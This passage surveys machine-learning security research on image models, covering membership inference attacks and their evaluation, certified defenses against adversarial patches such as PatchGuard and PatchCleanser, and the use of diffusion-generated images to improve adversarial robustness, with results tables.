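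MemGuard's inventors had tried two attacks that allowed for noise, but neither used full knowledge of how the defense generates that noise. Song and Mittal argued that the attacker should always be allowed to adapt to the defense, by training shadow models that include it and using those models to set the attack's thresholds. Two years before its first jailbreak paper, the Princeton group thus applied to privacy the standard that Carlini and Wagner had set for detectors of adversarial examples.

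Song and Mittal also wanted to know which records were most exposed. Their privacy risk score is the probability that a record was a member, given the model's output. If members and non-members are equally common, it is

r = q_in / (q_in + q_out)

where q_in is the share of members in the record's class that receive this modified entropy from a shadow model, and q_out is the share of non-members that do. If 6% of members and 2% of non-members receive it, the score is 0.75. On the shopping records, the scores differed from the actual share of members by a root-mean-square error of 0.05 to 0.09, compared with about 0.26 for the outputs of an attack network.

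The scores also showed that adversarial regularization lowered the average risk on the shopping model but raised it for a few people. No member scored above 0.8 on the undefended model. On the defended model, 0.2% of members scored above 0.9, and guesses based on that cutoff were right 83.3% of the time. The group's later method for finding poisoned samples, confusion training, also uses a membership-style test on individual samples.

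### How many members can an attacker name?

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, argued that average accuracy is the wrong measure of privacy. They compared two hypothetical attacks, one that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else, and another that is right about each person 50.05% of the time. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first is a serious threat. They proposed measuring the share of members an attack finds while wrongly flagging at most 0.1% of non-members.

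Their likelihood-ratio attack adjusts for how difficult each record is. The attacker trains many shadow models, half of them with the record and half without it, and rescales each model's confidence p in the correct label as log(p / (1 − p)). These values roughly follow a bell curve. The attacker fits one curve to the values from models that trained on the record and another to the values from those that did not, then compares how likely the target model's value is under each curve.

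For example, the target model might give a value of 4 to both a clear photograph of a stop sign and one of a sign half covered in snow. If shadow models give the clear photograph about 4 whether or not they trained on it, its value doesn't help show whether the target model trained on it. If they give the snowy one 4 after training on it and −1 otherwise, the target model almost certainly trained on it. A single threshold for all stop signs couldn't distinguish the two photographs, because the target model gives them the same value.

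Carlini and colleagues retested Song and Mittal's 2021 attack by this standard. On CIFAR-10, its average accuracy was 59.5%, but it found only 0.1% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate, no better than chance. The likelihood-ratio attack had a similar average accuracy, 63.8%, but found 8.4% of members. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, Song and Mittal's attack found 1.4% of members and the likelihood-ratio attack found 27.6%.

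The privacy risk score only partly answers this objection. It was meant to identify members with high confidence, but it adjusts for a record's class, not for the individual record. At its strictest cutoff on an undefended Texas100 model, it found 21.2% of members, and 85.4% of the records it labeled as members were correct. With equal numbers of members and non-members, that implies a false-positive rate of about 3.6%, far above the 0.1% limit.

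The objection applies more strongly to the 2019 results, because they are average accuracies from attacks that don't adjust for each record. The 75.67% for the robust CIFAR-10 model does not show how many training records an attacker could identify with confidence. For the ordinary model, where accuracy was 57.43%, a better attack could find many exposed records that the 2019 attacks missed. The difference between the models might therefore shrink or grow under the likelihood-ratio attack. The main experiments by Carlini and colleagues did not test this, because they included no adversarially trained models.

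### Newer evidence on robustness and privacy

In *DeMem*, Luo and Li (2024) ran the likelihood-ratio attack on adversarially trained models. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, the attack identified 20.29% of training examples on CIFAR-10 and 67.23% on CIFAR-100. Both figures are more than twice what Carlini and colleagues reported for ordinary models. But the two teams used different networks and training-set sizes, and Luo and Li did not include an ordinary model in their comparison. The 2019 finding probably holds under the stronger attack, though a comparison under identical conditions would be much better evidence.

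Luo and Li also found that some of the leak is avoidable. They added a penalty for uneven losses across each training batch, which discourages the model from memorizing unusual images. On CIFAR-10 this cut the share of members found from 20.29% to 12.39%, while robust accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

The likelihood-ratio attack may overstate the practical danger. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) found it much weaker against models trained with standard measures to prevent overfitting. Its guesses also became less reliable when the attacker had to set thresholds on shadow models and members made up at most 10% of the candidates. If only 1% of candidates were members, an attack with Luo and Li's CIFAR-10 rates would be wrong about roughly a third of the records it identified as members.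 These findings lower the estimate of absolute risk, but they don't show that robust and ordinary models are equally private.

Other researchers continue to build on the 2019 work or reach similar conclusions. In *Privacy Leaks by Adversaries* (2025), Xue, Sun and colleagues infer whether a record was in the training data from the number of steps an attack needs to turn it into an adversarial example. The survey *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the leak as a general trade-off that covers both empirical and certified defenses, which is a broader claim than the Fashion-MNIST results support.

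The newest evidence concerns model inversion, in which an attacker tries to reconstruct what a class of training images looks like, such as one person's face. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, argue that robust models are easier to invert because they rely on patterns that people can see. When the researchers reversed adversarial training, so that a network learned fragile patterns that people can't see, the share of successful reconstructions fell from 84% to 6.5%.

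This is evidence of a conflict between robustness and privacy, but it may not be the one that Song and colleagues measured. Torp and colleagues also trained a network on randomly shuffled labels, which it could learn only by memorizing each image. The network resisted reconstruction of its training images, but it labeled 99.6% of them correctly and only 0.1% of its test images. The simplest membership attack, which guesses that an image was in the training set whenever the network labels it correctly, should therefore work almost perfectly.

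Several newer defenses against inversion had seemed to protect privacy without reducing robustness. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, retested them with a different loss function and a learning rate ten times higher. The attack's success rate against one defense, NegLS, rose from 10.5% to 69.2%. Measured success also depended on which classifier scored the reconstructions. For one adversarially trained model, an ordinary classifier recognized the right person in 43.0% of the reconstructed faces, while a robust classifier did so in 90.1% of the same images.

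## 2020 to 2024: provable defenses against adversarial patches

Early defenses against adversarial patches failed much as the privacy defenses that Song and Mittal retested did. An adversarial patch is a bounded image region whose pixels the attacker controls completely, such as a sticker on a stop sign. One early defense tried to locate the patch and erase it, and another smoothed out suspicious areas. Ping-Yeh Chiang and colleagues broke both with adaptive attacks. They also built the first patch defense with a proof of robustness, but it required too much computation for high-resolution photographs.

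Chong Xiang led a series of projects at Princeton to make provable defenses against adversarial patches practical. Most of these defenses assume that the attacker knows everything about the defense and can put one patch of limited size anywhere on the image, even over the object.

### PatchGuard: limiting what a patch can reach

A typical image classifier computes many local features, each of which scores every label, and then averages the scores. A feature's receptive field is the part of the image that can affect it. In ResNet-50, a widely used network, receptive fields are 483 pixels wide, more than twice the width of the usual 224-pixel input, so a single patch can affect most of the features.

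In *PatchGuard*, Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) measured the effect of adversarial patches on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes. A patch covering 3% of the image made ResNet-50 misclassify 99.9% of the photographs. The patch raised the share of features that favored a wrong label from 59.9% to 84.4%, and some wrong labels received scores high enough to dominate the average.

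PatchGuard uses BagNet, a version of ResNet-50 in which each feature depends on only 17 by 17 pixels. A patch can then corrupt only a small square of features, at most w features wide:

w = ⌈(p + r − 1) / s⌉

Here p is the width of the patch, r the width of the receptive field and s the distance between neighboring receptive fields, all in pixels. The brackets mean rounding up. A patch covering 2% of the image is about 32 pixels wide. With r = 17 and s = 8, w is 6, so the patch can corrupt at most 36 of BagNet's 676 features.

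Xiang and colleagues call the next step robust masking. For each label, the defense sets negative scores to zero and removes the 6-by-6 window of features with the most evidence for that label. It then predicts the label with the highest remaining total.

On a patched stop sign, for example, the features outside the patch's reach might give "speed limit" a total of 18 points, with 4 of them in the strongest window. If the patch adds 500 points, the defense removes the corrupted window and the total returns to 18. If the attacker adds only 3 points to avoid detection, the defense removes the 4-point window instead, leaving 18 + 3 − 4 = 17. Neither patch raises the total above 18.

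The same reasoning works for any patch. Let t be the evidence for a wrong label outside the corrupted window, e the evidence inside it, and e′ the evidence that the defense removes. The final total is t + e − e′. The defense removes the window with the most evidence, and the corrupted window is one of the candidates, so e′ is at least e and the total never exceeds t.

An attacker can also erase evidence for the correct label. In the worst case, the patch erases all the evidence for "stop" in its window, and the defense then mistakenly removes the strongest remaining window for "stop". PatchGuard certifies an image if the correct label would still outscore every wrong label after both losses, for every possible patch position.

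Removing a window from a clean image has little effect on accuracy, which fell from 95.5% to 95.0% on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. PatchGuard certified 86.7% of ImageNette images against a patch covering 2% of the pixels. On the full ImageNet, it labeled only 54.6% of clean images correctly and certified 26.0%. Most of the loss in clean accuracy came from BagNet, whose small receptive fields make the proof possible but prevent each feature from using the wider context. Without any defense, BagNet reached 56.5%, compared with 76.1% for ResNet-50.

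Two earlier provable defenses from other groups, Clipped BagNet and De-randomized Smoothing, used small receptive fields. Xiang and colleagues showed that both fit a general framework, and they improved the results by removing suspicious evidence rather than only limiting its influence. RobustRAG, the group's later defense for text, also limits what a corrupted input can affect before combining results. A language model answers from each retrieved passage separately, and the defense then combines the answers securely.

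### PatchCleanser: covering the patch

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) moved the masking from the features to the image itself, so it works with any classifier. If a blank square hides the entire patch, the classifier receives an ordinary image with a piece missing and can usually still recognize the object. The defender doesn't know where the patch is, so the defense has to try masks in many positions and work out which prediction to trust.

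The defense first needs a covering mask set, in which at least one mask completely hides the patch wherever the attacker puts it. Suppose the image is a single row of six pixels, numbered 0 to 5, and the patch is two pixels long. Masks two pixels long must start at pixels 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 to cover every possible patch, so the defense needs five. With masks three pixels long, it needs only three, starting at pixels 0, 2 and 3. The mask at 0 covers patches that start at 0 or 1, the mask at 2 covers those at 2 or 3, and the mask at 3 covers those at 3 or 4.

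In general, masks that start s pixels apart must have a length of at least

m = p + s − 1

where p is the length of the patch. A patch that sticks out beyond the end of one mask will then fit under the next. Using fewer masks saves computation, but each mask has to be larger and hides more of the object.

For a photograph, the defense applies the same rule horizontally and vertically. The standard setting uses a 6-by-6 grid of masks. For a 224-pixel image and a 32-pixel patch, each mask is 64 pixels wide and hides about 8% of the image.

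In the first round, the defense classifies the image under each of the 36 masks. If all the predictions agree, it outputs that label and stops. Otherwise, it finds the majority label and examines each mask that produced a different one.

In the second round, the defense leaves one of these dissenting masks in place and adds each of the 36 masks in turn. If all the resulting predictions match the dissenting label, it outputs that label. Otherwise, it discards the dissenting mask and tries the next one. If it discards every dissenting mask, it outputs the majority label.

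For example, the classifier might label a patched stop sign "speed limit" under 34 masks, "yield" under one that hides only part of the patch, and "stop" under another that hides all of it. When the defense tests the "yield" mask, one of the second masks hides the whole patch and the prediction changes to "stop", so the defense discards "yield". When it tests the "stop" mask, the patch stays hidden, so the prediction is "stop" under every second mask and the defense outputs "stop".

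A clean image usually needs only 36 classifier calls, because the first-round predictions agree. Each mask whose prediction differs from the majority adds up to 35 more. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) gives the maximum as 666 distinct calls, 36 with a single mask and 630 with a pair. Certifying an image requires all 666.

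### Why PatchCleanser cannot return a wrong label on a certified image

The proof depends on a condition that Xiang and colleagues call two-mask correctness. The classifier must label the clean image correctly when any one or two of the masks are applied.

A mask that hides the whole patch also hides every difference between the patched image and the clean one. The certification has therefore already checked any prediction made with the patch fully hidden, and that prediction must be correct. As a result, the defense cannot return a wrong label at any of the three points where it can stop.

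The defense cannot stop after the first round with a wrong label, because all 36 predictions would have to be wrong. At least one mask hides the patch, and the prediction made with that mask is correct.

The defense can output a wrong label from a dissenting mask only if every second-round prediction for that mask is wrong. This cannot happen, because one of the second masks hides the patch, and adding it produces the correct label.

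If the majority label were wrong, the prediction made with the mask that hides the patch would differ from it, since that prediction is correct. All second-round predictions for that mask would also be correct, because the patch stays hidden. The defense would therefore output the correct label in the second round instead of the majority label.

The proof makes no assumption about what the patch looks like or how the attacker designed it. It allows the attacker to choose the prediction whenever any part of the patch remains visible, so it covers attackers who know the masks, the algorithm and the classifier's weights.

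A certificate bounds the effect of every attack in the threat model, including adaptive ones, so Xiang and colleagues didn't need to run any. A critic can still look for an error in the proof or the code, or argue that real attackers can do things the threat model excludes.

The first round closely resembles an earlier defense, Minority Reports, which raises an alarm when predictions on masked images disagree. An attacker can trigger the alarm on purpose, and a driverless car may have no human to take over. The Princeton group added the second round, which recovers the correct label.

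### Results on ImageNet

The best version of PatchCleanser used a Vision Transformer, a network that divides an image into tiles and compares them with each other. It labeled 83.9% of clean ImageNet images correctly, compared with 84.8% for the same network without the defense. It certified 62.1% of images against a square patch covering 2% of the pixels. PatchGuard, the best earlier defense, had certified 26.0%, and BagCert, the next best, 22.7%. PatchCleanser certified more images under attack than these earlier defenses labeled correctly without one.

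Some of the improvement came from the newer network. With a ResNet, which is closer to the network PatchGuard used, PatchCleanser certified 53.0%. That is still twice PatchGuard's figure, so most of the gain came from being able to use a classifier with large receptive fields.

By default, Xiang and colleagues also fine-tuned each classifier on images with two large squares missing, which helped it cope with masks. Even so, the defense labeled about 22% of the images correctly when clean but couldn't certify them. A single wrong prediction among the 666 prevents certification, even if no actual patch could exploit it.

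PatchCleanser's main drawback was that it was slow, taking 672 milliseconds per image compared with 44 for PatchGuard. Using fewer masks reduced the time to 79 milliseconds, but certified accuracy fell to 44.3%.

### PatchCURE: trading accuracy for speed

PatchCleanser is slow because it runs the whole classifier for every mask. *PatchCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reduces the repeated work by splitting the classifier in two. The first part runs once, and its small receptive fields limit how many features a patch can corrupt. The defense then applies PatchCleanser's double masking to the first part's features, so only the second part runs repeatedly.

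PatchCURE builds the first part of its network from a Vision Transformer, restricted so that each tile can exchange information only with a small group of others. Splitting the network later makes the defense faster because fewer layers must run repeatedly. If the split comes at the beginning, PatchCURE is the same as PatchCleanser.

The table gives their results on ImageNet against a patch covering 2% of the pixels, with all speeds measured on the same type of graphics card. PatchCleanser's figures are slightly lower than in the original paper because its network had no additional pretraining data.

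| Defense | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Vision Transformer) | 83.7% | 0% | 191.7 |
| PatchCURE, fastest | 78.3% | 44.2% | 189.9 |
| PatchCURE, split after layer 9 of 12 | 80.0% | 46.7% | 58.4 |
| PatchCURE, most robust | 82.5% | 61.6% | 2.0 |
| PatchCleanser, faster setting | 82.0% | 55.1% | 12.5 |
| PatchCleanser, most robust | 82.5% | 61.1% | 2.1 |
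| PatchGuard | 54.6% | 26.0% | 177.4 |
| BagCert | 45.3% | 22.7% | 181.4 |
| De-randomized Smoothing | 44.4% | 14.0% | 1.5 |
| Clipped BagNet | 49.5% | 7.1% | 181.5 |

The fastest version is the main advance. It runs almost as quickly as an undefended network, and its certified accuracy is 18 percentage points higher than PatchGuard's. An intermediate version, which splits the network after layer 9, is about three times slower and adds only 2.5 points. Reaching 61.6% certified accuracy makes the defense 95 times slower than the fastest version. The fastest version is also the most sensitive to larger patches, because its features depend on wide strips of the image.

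### Protecting object detectors

A self-driving car has to find objects as well as label them. In a patch hiding attack, a patch makes an object detector miss something, such as a pedestrian. Xiang and Mittal built the first provable defense against this attack, *DetectorGuard* (2021). It uses a robust image classifier to estimate where objects are, and raises an alarm if the ordinary detector has found nothing there. Like Minority Reports, it detects an attack without recovering the missing object. In the group's later tests, it raised false alarms on up to 5.2% of clean images.

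*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) instead recovers the object. It draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image. For each line, it runs the detector twice, hiding a different side each time, for a total of 120 masked images. If a line doesn't cross the patch, hiding the side that contains the patch removes it completely. Unlike PatchCleanser, ObjectSeeker can run without an estimate of the patch's size.

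The detector often finds the same object in many of the masked images, so the defense has to remove duplicate boxes. An attacker could exploit this step by creating a decoy box that makes the defense delete a genuine one. ObjectSeeker therefore discards a box from a masked image only if a box from the full image covers more than 60% of it. If the discarded box lay entirely on the pedestrian, the full-image box must also overlap the pedestrian.

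The group measured certified recall, the share of objects that no allowed patch can hide. The table shows certified recall for a patch covering 1% of the image. Both defenses use the same base detector. VOC and COCO are standard detection datasets with 20 and 80 object types, respectively.

| Patch position | DetectorGuard, VOC | ObjectSeeker, VOC | DetectorGuard, COCO | ObjectSeeker, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
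| Far from the object | 32.7% | 61.9% | 13.7% | 44.6% |
| Close to the object | 25.1% | 49.8% | 8.0% | 31.8% |
| Over the object | 12.0% | 21.5% | 3.0% | 18.1% |

The last row matters most, because an attacker who can put a patch anywhere will usually put it over the object. Even there, the guarantee is weak, because an object counts as detected if a box overlaps any part of it, and these figures don't require the correct label. When Xiang and colleagues also required the correct label, ObjectSeeker's figures in the last row fell to 18.0% on VOC and 15.5% on COCO.

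ObjectSeeker also needs far more computation than DetectorGuard, which takes about twice as long as the base detector. When running time is limited to less than 20 times the base detector's, DetectorGuard certifies more objects. Neither defense guarantees that the detector won't report objects that aren't there, so their guarantees don't cover the false traffic signs that the group had printed in 2018.

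### What a certificate does not cover

A certificate holds only for patches no larger than the defender assumed. A larger patch may extend beyond every mask, so the proof no longer applies. Defenders can choose a high estimate to be safe, but protection against larger patches is weaker. Xiang and colleagues certified 46.1% of ImageNet images against a patch 64 pixels wide, but only 20.5% against one 112 pixels wide, which covers a quarter of the image. ObjectSeeker can run without a size estimate, but certifying its robustness still requires one, because no defense can guarantee anything against patches of unlimited size.

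PatchCleanser's certified accuracy also depends on the shape and number of patches. On 500 ImageNet images, it certified 68.2% against a square covering 1% of the pixels, but 49.8% against any rectangle of that area. It certified 63.2% against one patch covering 2%, but 45.8% against two patches covering 1% each. Certifying against two patches requires checking combinations of four masks.

Some of the attacks on traffic signs therefore fall outside the standard threat model. Eykholt and colleagues put several stickers on a stop sign rather than one. The Princeton group's altered logos changed the whole sign, so a mask that removed the attack would also remove the object. Small changes spread across the entire image, like those in a standard PGD attack, also fall outside it.

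A certified accuracy of 62.1% estimates how often the defense will hold on images similar to the test set, but a user can't tell from it whether any particular image is safe. Certification requires a clean image and its correct label, and a deployed system doesn't have these when, for example, a car's camera captures a new road sign.

*MRCert* (2026) tries to close this gap by issuing certificates after deployment, even for images that may already contain a patch, which PatchCleanser can't do. But without the correct label, a system can confirm only that a patch has not changed its prediction. In an earlier method of this kind, an attacker could obtain a certificate for a wrong label if the classifier also mislabeled the clean image.

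### Newer defenses and a test on traffic signs

PatchCleanser remains a standard comparison for new defenses. In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) reported up to 13.4 percentage points higher certified accuracy than PatchCleanser with only one round of masking. Their method arranges the masks so that exactly k of them hide the patch, wherever it is. If the predictions disagree and one label appears exactly k times, the method outputs that label.

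This rule seems to leave a gap. Suppose k = 2 and the image shows a stop sign. The two masks that hide the patch give "stop", but an attacker might design the patch so that exactly two other masks give "speed limit" and all the rest give "stop". The method would then output "speed limit", the only label that appears exactly twice. PatchCleanser's second round prevents this kind of attack. CertMask's certified accuracy isn't comparable to PatchCleanser's unless something else in CertMask also prevents it.

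*Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) pursues the easier goal of certifying that the correct label stays among the classifier's top few guesses. In its tests, the method still certified 29.9% to 57.3% of samples against patches 96 pixels wide. This guarantee may be enough when a person reviews a short list of suggestions, but a car has to act on one label.

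Saxena and colleagues tested PatchCleanser on German traffic signs, which the Princeton group had attacked in 2018. With normally trained classifiers, PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% to 4.8% of the images against a patch covering 2.4% of the pixels. When it masks the center of a sign, it often hides the number or symbol that identifies the sign. In one network, masks there caused errors on 50% to 59% of images, and PatchCleanser certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs.

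PatchCleanser's inventors trained their classifiers on masked images by default, so these results exaggerate the weakness of the defense as they used it. Saxena and colleagues similarly trained on pairs of the defense's own masks, choosing masks near the center more often. Certified accuracy rose to 53.5% for a small network and 60.0% for a ResNet-50, while accuracy on clean images fell by 0.6 and 2.4 points, respectively.

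They also attacked the signs with actual digital patches, and the defended ResNet-50 labeled 85.7% correctly. They had designed those patches to fool the undefended classifier, so an adaptive attacker might push accuracy below 85.7%, but no single square patch of that size could push it below 60.0% on the same images.

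## 2021 to 2022: synthetic images as training data for robustness

Adversarial training remained the usual defense against small changes spread across a whole image, which the patch certificates don't cover. The robustness it produces is often much weaker on new images than on the training images, as the group's privacy experiments had shown. More training data narrows this gap. In 2018 Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues proved that, for some simple kinds of data, one example can be enough to learn ordinary classification, but the number needed for robust classification grows with the size of the input.

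CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. Several teams improved robust accuracy substantially by adding photographs from an archive called 80 Million Tiny Images. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) reports that the best robust accuracy at the time was 65.87% with extra photographs and 57.14% without. But the archive's owners withdrew it because it contained offensive images, and many tasks have no such archive.

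### Training on generated images

In *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021), Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues proposed generating the missing training images. They call the generator's output a proxy distribution, an approximation of the real data that they can sample without limit. Their main generator was a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into an image by removing a little noise at a time. It was trained only on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images.

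The researchers used 10 million of its images. The generator doesn't supply labels, so they labeled the images with an ordinary classifier that was 99.0% accurate on the CIFAR-10 test set. They then ran adversarial training on both kinds of image:

minimize over θ: γ · (adversarial loss on real images) + (1 − γ) · (adversarial loss on synthetic images)

Of the values of γ tried, 0.4 worked best. Each batch contained half real and half synthetic images, so training took twice as long as usual, regardless of the total number of synthetic images.

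Gowal and colleagues at DeepMind investigated how a generator can add useful data to the 50,000 images it learned from. They found each generated image's nearest neighbor among training images, test images and other generated images. Images made by blending pairs of training images, a common way to enlarge a dataset, had a training image as their nearest neighbor 90% of the time. For diffusion images, the nearest neighbor was a training image 29.3% of the time and a test image 29.2% of the time, so the generator was producing plausible new images rather than near-copies of its training images.

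### Why robustness carries over to real images

A classifier that resists attacks on synthetic images might still fail on real ones. Sehwag and colleagues proved a limit on this loss. They defined the average robustness of a classifier h on a distribution D as the average distance from an image to the nearest input that h gets wrong:

R(h, D) = average over (x, y) from D of [ min d(x, x′) over all x′ with h(x′) ≠ y ]

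Now pair every real image with a synthetic image of the same class, choosing the pairs so that the average distance between partners is as small as possible. That smallest average, taken over all classes, is the conditional Wasserstein distance W. If the real distribution D and the proxy distribution P contain each class equally often, then for any classifier

| R(h, P) − R(h, D) | ≤ W(P, D)

The proof uses the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Suppose a real photograph of a stop sign is 2 units from its synthetic partner, and the nearest input that the classifier gets wrong is 5 units from the synthetic image. The route from the photograph to that input through the synthetic image is 7 units long, so the photograph's nearest error is at most 7 units away. It is also at least 3 units away, because any closer error would be less than 5 units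 from the synthetic image. The two images' robustness therefore differs by at most 2, the distance between them. Averaging over all the pairs gives the theorem.

The bound is as tight as it can be for a given classifier, because the loss equals W for some proxy distributions. But it concerns average distance, while the experiments measure the share of images still classified correctly under attacks of a fixed maximum size, and the average can be high even when many images are fragile. W is also very hard to estimate from samples of photographs. The researchers checked the theorem on artificial data drawn from normal distributions, for which they could calculate a distance directly. For CIFAR-10, the theorem gives a reason to look for a generator close to the real data, but it doesn't guarantee any level of robustness.

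### Choosing a generator

To compare generators, Sehwag and colleagues needed a substitute for W. One candidate was a discriminator, a classifier trained to distinguish synthetic images from real ones. An ordinary discriminator could not usefully rank the generators, because it was at least 98.3% accurate on all seven they tested. A neural network can detect faint traces that have little to do with how close the synthetic images are to real ones.

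They therefore trained discriminators to withstand an attacker who can change every image by up to ε. If real and synthetic images are close, a small budget is enough to make them indistinguishable, and accuracy drops to 50%. Their measure, ARC, adds up the discriminator's advantage over guessing across all budgets:

ARC = ∫ (A(ε) − ½) dε, for ε from 0 to infinity

where A(ε) is the accuracy of the best discriminator against budget ε. Suppose every real image is 2 units from its synthetic partner. An attacker who moves both images 1 unit can make them meet in the middle. A discriminator that is perfect below that budget and guesses above it has an ARC of 1 × ½ = 0.5, which is a quarter of the distance.

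The researchers proved that W is always at least 4 × ARC. A high ARC therefore proves that a generator is far from the real data. It would be more useful to prove that a generator is close, but a low ARC doesn't do that, so the case for ARC depends on experiments.

For each generator, the researchers trained a small network, ResNet-18, on one million synthetic images alone and measured its robust accuracy on real CIFAR-10 test images. The older generators were all generative adversarial networks (GANs), which are trained to produce images that a discriminator misclassifies as real. The table compares ARC with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), the most common measure of image quality. Lower is better for both.

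| Generator | Robust accuracy on real images | FID | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM (diffusion) | 53.1% | 3.17 | 0.06 |
| StyleGAN | 45.0% | 2.92 | 0.32 |
| WGAN-ALP | 43.5% | 12.96 | 1.09 |
| E2GAN | 39.6% | 11.26 | 1.19 |
| DiffCrBigGAN | 33.7% | 4.30 | 1.30 |
| NDA | 33.4% | 12.61 | 1.43 |
| DiffBigGAN | 32.4% | 4.61 | 1.55 |

ARC ranks all seven models correctly. FID puts StyleGAN first and WGAN-ALP last, although WGAN-ALP was the third most useful. FID compares the average and spread of features that an object-recognition network computes from real and synthetic images. Two sets of images can have the same average and spread even when small pixel changes can't turn one set into the other. GANs also tend to produce sharp images with little variety. In the test by Gowal and colleagues, 70% of the images from one GAN, BigGAN, had another generated image as their nearest neighbor, compared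 with 42% for the diffusion model.

The same network reached only 48.7% when trained on the 50,000 real images, so a million diffusion images were more useful for training than the real images they were derived from.

Seven generators on one dataset are a small test, and FID is still useful for some comparisons. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) varied the number of noise-removal steps in one diffusion model. Going from 5 steps to 20 lowered FID from 35.54 to 1.82 and raised robust accuracy from 57.78% to 63.35%. FID seems to work for comparing versions of one generator but not for comparing different kinds.

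### AutoAttack and RobustBench

The robust accuracies in this line of work come from AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein built at the University of Tübingen so that defenders could no longer flatter their own defenses with badly tuned attacks. It runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that survived the previous ones:

1. A version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and uses the ordinary training loss.
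2. The same attack with a loss based on ratios of score differences. A network can make the ordinary gradient vanish by scaling up all its scores, but scaling leaves these ratios unchanged.
3. An attack called FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label.
4. Square Attack, a black-box attack that needs no gradients.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) tested more than 50 published models. In all but one case, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, often by more than 10 percentage points.

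Sehwag helped turn this test into a public ranking. He shared first authorship of *RobustBench* (2020) with Croce and Maksym Andriushchenko, and Mittal was a co-author. The RobustBench team runs AutoAttack on submitted models itself and publishes many of the models. The team's early analysis also qualified the Princeton group's privacy findings, since some of the robust models leaked no more than standard ones.

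AutoAttack is the same for every defense, so it is not an adaptive attack. RobustBench deals with this partly by excluding defenses known to mislead standard attacks, such as models with zero gradients, randomized models and models that solve an optimization problem for each input. It also accepts results from adaptive attacks and lists the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found. MeanSparse, for example, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first on CIFAR-10. RobustBench lists it second because an attack that replaced part of the model with a smoother function when computing gradients cut its score to 73.10%.

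### How much the synthetic images helped

The table shows the Princeton results under AutoAttack, which could change each pixel by up to 8/255, or 2/255 for ImageNet. CelebA contains human faces and AFHQ animal faces. The researchers shrank the ImageNet photographs to 64 by 64 pixels. The synthetic images come from diffusion models, except for AFHQ, where they come from StyleGAN.

| Dataset | Real images | Synthetic images | Robust accuracy without | Robust accuracy with |
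|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 50,000 | 10 million | 48.7% | 55.7% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | 50,000 | 10 million | 53.1% | 60.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 1 million | 27.8% | 31.2% |
| CelebA | 120,000 | 1 million | 60.2% | 63.4% |
| AFHQ | 15,000 | 300,000 | 84.3% | 86.5% |
| ImageNet | 1.2 million | 400,000 | 28.1% | 28.4% |

On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained with synthetic images was more robust than a network with 16 times as many parameters trained without them, which reached 53.4% robust accuracy. Adding synthetic images also raised the larger network's accuracy on clean images from 84.9% to 87.0%, whereas training for robustness usually lowers it.

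The reported gain of 7.5 points, however, is measured against a 2019 training method. According to RobustBench, a 2020 method had already reached 56.17% with the same network and no extra data, so the gain over that method was about 4.4 points. On CIFAR-100, earlier methods without extra data had reached 29.3% with the same network and 30.0% with a larger one, so the gain was between 1 and 2 points rather than 3.4.

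Synthetic images barely improved robustness on ImageNet, which already has plenty of real images and for which the researchers generated only a third as many synthetic ones. Gowal and colleagues also found a small gain on ImageNet, from 44.44% to 45.30%, using a different network, image size and budget.

The advantage of diffusion models was large only on CIFAR-10. There, StyleGAN images slightly reduced robust accuracy, from 53.1% to 52.5%, while diffusion images raised it to 60.6%. On CelebA, robust accuracy was 63.1% with images from the best GAN and 63.4% with diffusion images. The CIFAR-10 result may also exaggerate the weakness of GANs, because when Gowal and colleagues tuned the mix of real and synthetic images separately for each generator, StyleGAN2 images added 3.73 points and diffusion images added 6.29.

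Sehwag and colleagues also used synthetic images to improve certified robust accuracy with a defense called randomized smoothing. The defense classifies many copies of an image, each with different random noise, and takes a majority vote. If the majority is large enough, a proof guarantees that no change below a certain total size can alter the result. For changes of up to about 2/255 per pixel on CIFAR-10, synthetic images raised certified accuracy from 58.6% to 66.2%. Adding 500,000 real photographs instead had given 63.8%.

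### Better generators and more images

Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, independently added diffusion images to adversarial training at about the same time as the Princeton paper. The Princeton paper's distinctive parts were the transfer bound, ARC and the certified results. The following table traces the CIFAR-10 record for models trained without extra real images.

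| Work | Synthetic images | Network parameters | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sehwag and colleagues | 10 million | 46 million | 87.0% | 60.6% |
| Gowal and colleagues | 100 million | 267 million | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| Wang and colleagues | 50 million | 267 million | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 300 million | over 316 million | 93.7% | 73.7% |

Wang and colleagues used the same network design and number of training epochs as Gowal and colleagues, but half as many synthetic images. Most of their 4.6-point improvement therefore probably came from using a newer diffusion model, which also needs no separate labeler because it generates images of a requested class.

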